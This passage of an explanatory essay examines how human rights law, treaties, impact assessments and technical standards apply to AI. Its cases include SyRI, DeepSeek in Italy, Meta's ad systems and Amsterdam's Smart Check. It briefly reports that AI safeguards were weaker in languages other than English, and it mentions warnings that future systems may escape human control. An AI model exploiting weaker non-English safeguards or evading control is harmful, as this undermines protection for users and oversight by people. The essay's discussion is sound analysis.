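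The state has since expanded data sharing in other areas. A law that took effect in March 2025 lets four existing partnerships pool information to fight organised crime and money laundering and to handle complex cases such as domestic violence. The government stresses the law's strict conditions and safeguards (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). The coalition that defeated SyRI had asked the Senate to reject the bill, which it called "Super SyRI" and considered more sweeping than the original (*Civil rights coalition*, published by Privacy First). The comparison is partly unfair, since the new law isn't aimed at benefit claimants in poor districts. But the law suggests that the 2020 ruling stopped SyRI without settling how much data the state may combine.

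### Two cases from 2025

A regulator can act much faster than a court. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and on what legal basis. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after its request, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order applied to the chatbot service, not to downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models.

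The other case involved equality law and a harm that was harder to see. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements discriminated indirectly by sex. The campaign group Global Witness had placed advertisements without targeting either sex and recorded who saw them. Facebook showed those for receptionists, for example, mostly to women and those for mechanics mostly to men. This evidence shifted the burden of proof to Meta, Facebook's owner, which failed to convince the institute that its system did not discriminate. The finding gave women who missed job advertisements a strong argument, but the institute's rulings are not binding, so it did not force Meta to change the algorithm.

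### A treaty that one party has ratified

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the convention used against SyRI, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Twenty states and the EU have signed it, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. The only ratification so far is the EU's, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

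The treaty requires its parties to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The main dispute was whether it should also cover private companies, as PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted. Under the final text, each party must address the risks that companies create, either by applying the treaty's obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed that the EU join. Norway chose to apply the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the obligations to companies through the AI Act, so they will have little effect on high-risk systems before December 2027.

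The treaty has three exemptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence, and it mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes that the security exemption applies whatever kind of organisation does the work, so a private contractor can benefit too. A welfare fraud model would be hard to exempt on security grounds, but a system that identifies people at protests might qualify if the government describes it as a security measure.

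The treaty leaves enforcement mostly to the parties. They must provide remedies, keep enough documentation for people to contest decisions, and set up independent domestic oversight. They report to a conference of all the parties, but the treaty creates no court. The lack of a court matters less for a Dutch claimant, because she can already use the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a court in Strasbourg. The treaty could add more in signatory countries outside Europe, if they ratify it.

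### Assessing the effect on rights in advance

Rights lawyers have also developed their own checks for use before an AI system launches. The Council of Europe's method, HUDERIA, dates from November 2024 and has four parts. An organisation first looks for signs of danger in the system's setting and uses what it finds to decide how thorough the other parts should be. It consults the people whom the system could affect. It then rates each possible harm to rights by its scale, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely it is. Finally, it writes a plan for avoiding or reducing the harm and giving people a remedy.

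Three of the four ratings concern how bad the harm would be, so a grave harm counts heavily even if it is unlikely.

The AI Act has a narrower check, the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27.

| | HUDERIA | Article 27 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance that nobody has to follow | Compulsory, starting with the other high-risk duties on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
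| Who carries it out | Any public body or company | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Affected people | Consulting them is part of the method | Article 27 does not require consultation |
| If the danger is serious | The plan can include dropping the system | The user describes its safeguards, but no authority has to approve them |

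Under Article 27, the office must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system might harm, who will supervise it, and how people can complain. The office sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Most public bodies must also put a summary in a public EU database, where a claimant's lawyer could start looking for evidence.

The SyRI case gives reason to doubt that an assessment alone protects people. The Dutch state had assessed the SyRI law's effect on data protection and argued that individual projects therefore did not need their own assessments. The court rejected this, partly because the assessment predated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. An assessment of a law can't show what happens when a city links particular files about a particular neighbourhood. Article 27 avoids part of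 this problem because its assessment covers an actual use, but it lets an office rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's.

### What a rights claim cannot easily do

Someone has to bring the claim. The SyRI ruling came just over 22 months after the coalition sued and six years after the law took effect. The court ordered the state to pay €3,250.51 in legal costs, almost certainly a small part of what such a case costs to bring. It also ruled that the benefit recipients' council and the two writers could not bring their claims. The people closest to the harm therefore depended on organisations that focused mainly on other issues, such as privacy and the rule of law.

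Proof is often harder than in the SyRI case. PACE's equality committee warns that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge". In the earlier example of two groups, the model wrongly flagged 17.1 per cent of honest claimants in one and 4.4 per cent in the other, a gap of 12.7 percentage points. Suppose a lawyer finds 20 honest claimants from each group. The margin of error on the difference between two rates is about

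2 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where *p* is each group's rate and *n* the number of people from it. For 20 people from each group, the margin is 19 points, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. With 200 from each, the margin falls to 6 points and the gap is clear. A claimant's lawyer is unlikely to find 400 such people, while the welfare office has the records of all of them.

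Data protection law gives individuals some help. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in her case that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data, and that a formula alone is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the court or regulator, which then decides what she may see. Such an explanation would help a claimant contest her own flag, but it would not show her how the model treated everybody else.

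Rights claims also work poorly for harms spread thinly over many people. If a chatbot shifts a million voters' opinions slightly, no single voter can show that it changed her vote. Courts sometimes let an association sue instead. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a climate claim against Switzerland from an association of older women but rejected the claims of four individual members, who had not shown that climate change affected them seriously enough.

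Catastrophes are a harder problem because compensation does little for the people killed, but rights law can also require prevention. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people who lived beside it. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that Turkey had violated their right to life, because experts had warned the authorities about the danger two years earlier and the authorities had not dealt with it.

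An AI safety institute could provide the same kind of warning. A published finding that a model helps people make a pathogen would make it hard for a government to claim later that it hadn't known. A secret finding would be much less useful to a court. But the Istanbul experts described a known hazard at one site. A warning that future systems may escape human control is much less specific, and a court would probably leave the response to the government.

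### Putting rights questions to engineers

The UN human rights office's 2023 report on technical standard-setting urges standards bodies to examine early on how a proposed standard could affect human rights, to open their procedures, and to remove obstacles to participation such as fees. A committee writing a standard on record-keeping might then start by asking who will need the records, and require the system to record the reason for each flag in words that officials can pass on to the claimant.

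Internet engineers have tried the first part of this. In 2017 a research group of the Internet Research Task Force, which works alongside the body that writes the internet's technical standards, published a list of human rights questions for protocol designers. One is whether a design lets someone between the sender and the recipient read or block messages. The group issued updated guidelines in 2024. Designers are free to ignore the questions, and nobody seems to have counted how many protocols have changed because of them. The attempts to open up JTC 21 deal more with who takes part than with this kind of review.

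Alais (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, thinks standards can extend rights protections across borders where laws can't. He starts from a dispute in February 2026, when the US defence department blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Alais objects to a system in which protection from surveillance depends on a chief executive's convictions, and points out that people in other countries had no say. He considers standards the most accessible way for states that neither build AI nor negotiate these contracts to influence the rules.

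Alais's example doesn't support his remedy very well. A voluntary standard would not have stopped a defence department that was willing to blacklist its supplier, and he says that ISO/IEC 42001 constrains only those required to use it. His argument works better for ordinary purchases. If a standard required the seller of a fraud model to support an appeals process and hand over error rates for each group, a small country could put that standard in every contract instead of negotiating alone with each foreign supplier. The country would still need some influence over the standard's wording.

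Technical bodies have so far mostly made promises. In a joint statement in Seoul in 2025, the global standards bodies ISO and IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency committed to more work on human rights. Alais says they were to report on progress within a year. Those reports should show whether the commitment has changed any clause in a standard.

### An African definition of safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes redefining safety in terms of threats to people and the environment from both technology and the society that uses it, and starting policy from the human rights of those most vulnerable to harm. The dangers it lists include police facial recognition in Uganda and AI-altered audio in Kenya's 2022 election, alongside dangers that the existing institutes study. The paper found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states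 measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that no African country had an AI safety institute.

One proposal would create an African AI safety institute, a yearly forum under the African Union, and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. The language tests would be the most immediate change. An evaluator could ask a model for help with the same crime in English and Hausa and compare how often it refuses, or check whether it gives a voter the correct election date in both. A safeguard that works only in English leaves Hausa speakers less protected, which is a problem of equal treatment as well as security.

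The international network of safety institutes has tried a small version of this. In a joint exercise published in 2025, its members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and covered privacy as well as crime. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in languages other than English. The exercise shows that institutes can do this work with methods similar to those they already use, but it did not involve the larger change that Segun and colleagues want. To assess facial recognition in Uganda, for example, testers would have to study the police as well as the software, which might be difficult for an institute that depends on government funding.

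### When a court supervises the metric

A settlement in the United States went further than any of these proposals. In 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act in how it distributed housing advertisements. Meta agreed to stop using one of its tools for choosing audiences and to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with everyone eligible to see it. The parties then agreed that, by the end of 2023, the difference between the two groups had to be no more than 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of the advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81 per cent when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer checked the results, and a federal court could enforce the agreement until June 2026.

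The settlement reduced equal treatment to a numerical target, as critics fear standards committees will. But a public authority negotiated the target for one company and one use under an act of Congress, and Meta had to answer to a judge if it missed it. The agreement had gaps, since it let some advertisements exceed the limit and relied on estimates of people's race. It also depended on a Justice Department willing to bring the case.

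### Rights language without power

A serious objection to joining the two approaches is that a rights adviser on a committee, or a chapter on rights in a standard, can make a technical body look as though it has dealt with the issue. The company then shows its certificate to the welfare office, and the office shows it to the claimant who complains, but nobody has gained the power to stop anything. Rights groups might even make matters worse by taking part, because their names make the result harder to attack. The draft quality standard gives this worry some support, since it only recommends consulting people about their rights.

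Amsterdam shows how the objection can apply to a careful project. The city spent years developing Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. To make it fair, the city tested for bias, hired outside reviewers and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the council opposed the project, but the city went ahead with a trial on real applications. Engineers had corrected an early version that wrongly flagged people with a migration background too often, but in the trial the model was biased in other directions, including against women, and did no better than the city's own staff. The city abandoned Smart Check in 2023.

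The city had continued despite the recipients' objections, and it stopped because of the tests. This supports the critics, because the council could object to the project but not block it. It also weakens the claim that protecting rights requires little technical work, since without the tests Amsterdam might be using the model today. The result depended on officials who were willing to abandon a project after spending years on it, and the Dutch state's conduct in the SyRI case suggests that not every government would do so.

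A legal power can make the response less dependent on goodwill. Article 77 of the AI Act allows public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, to obtain the documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system. If the documents don't show whether the system has violated someone's rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. An equality body could use this power to get the error rates that a claimant's lawyer can't calculate from data on 40 people. The claimant has no right to demand the tests herself, and much of the documentation need not exist until the high-risk duties begin. The market surveillance authority will need staff with the skills to run the tests, which AI safety institutes have spent three years building.
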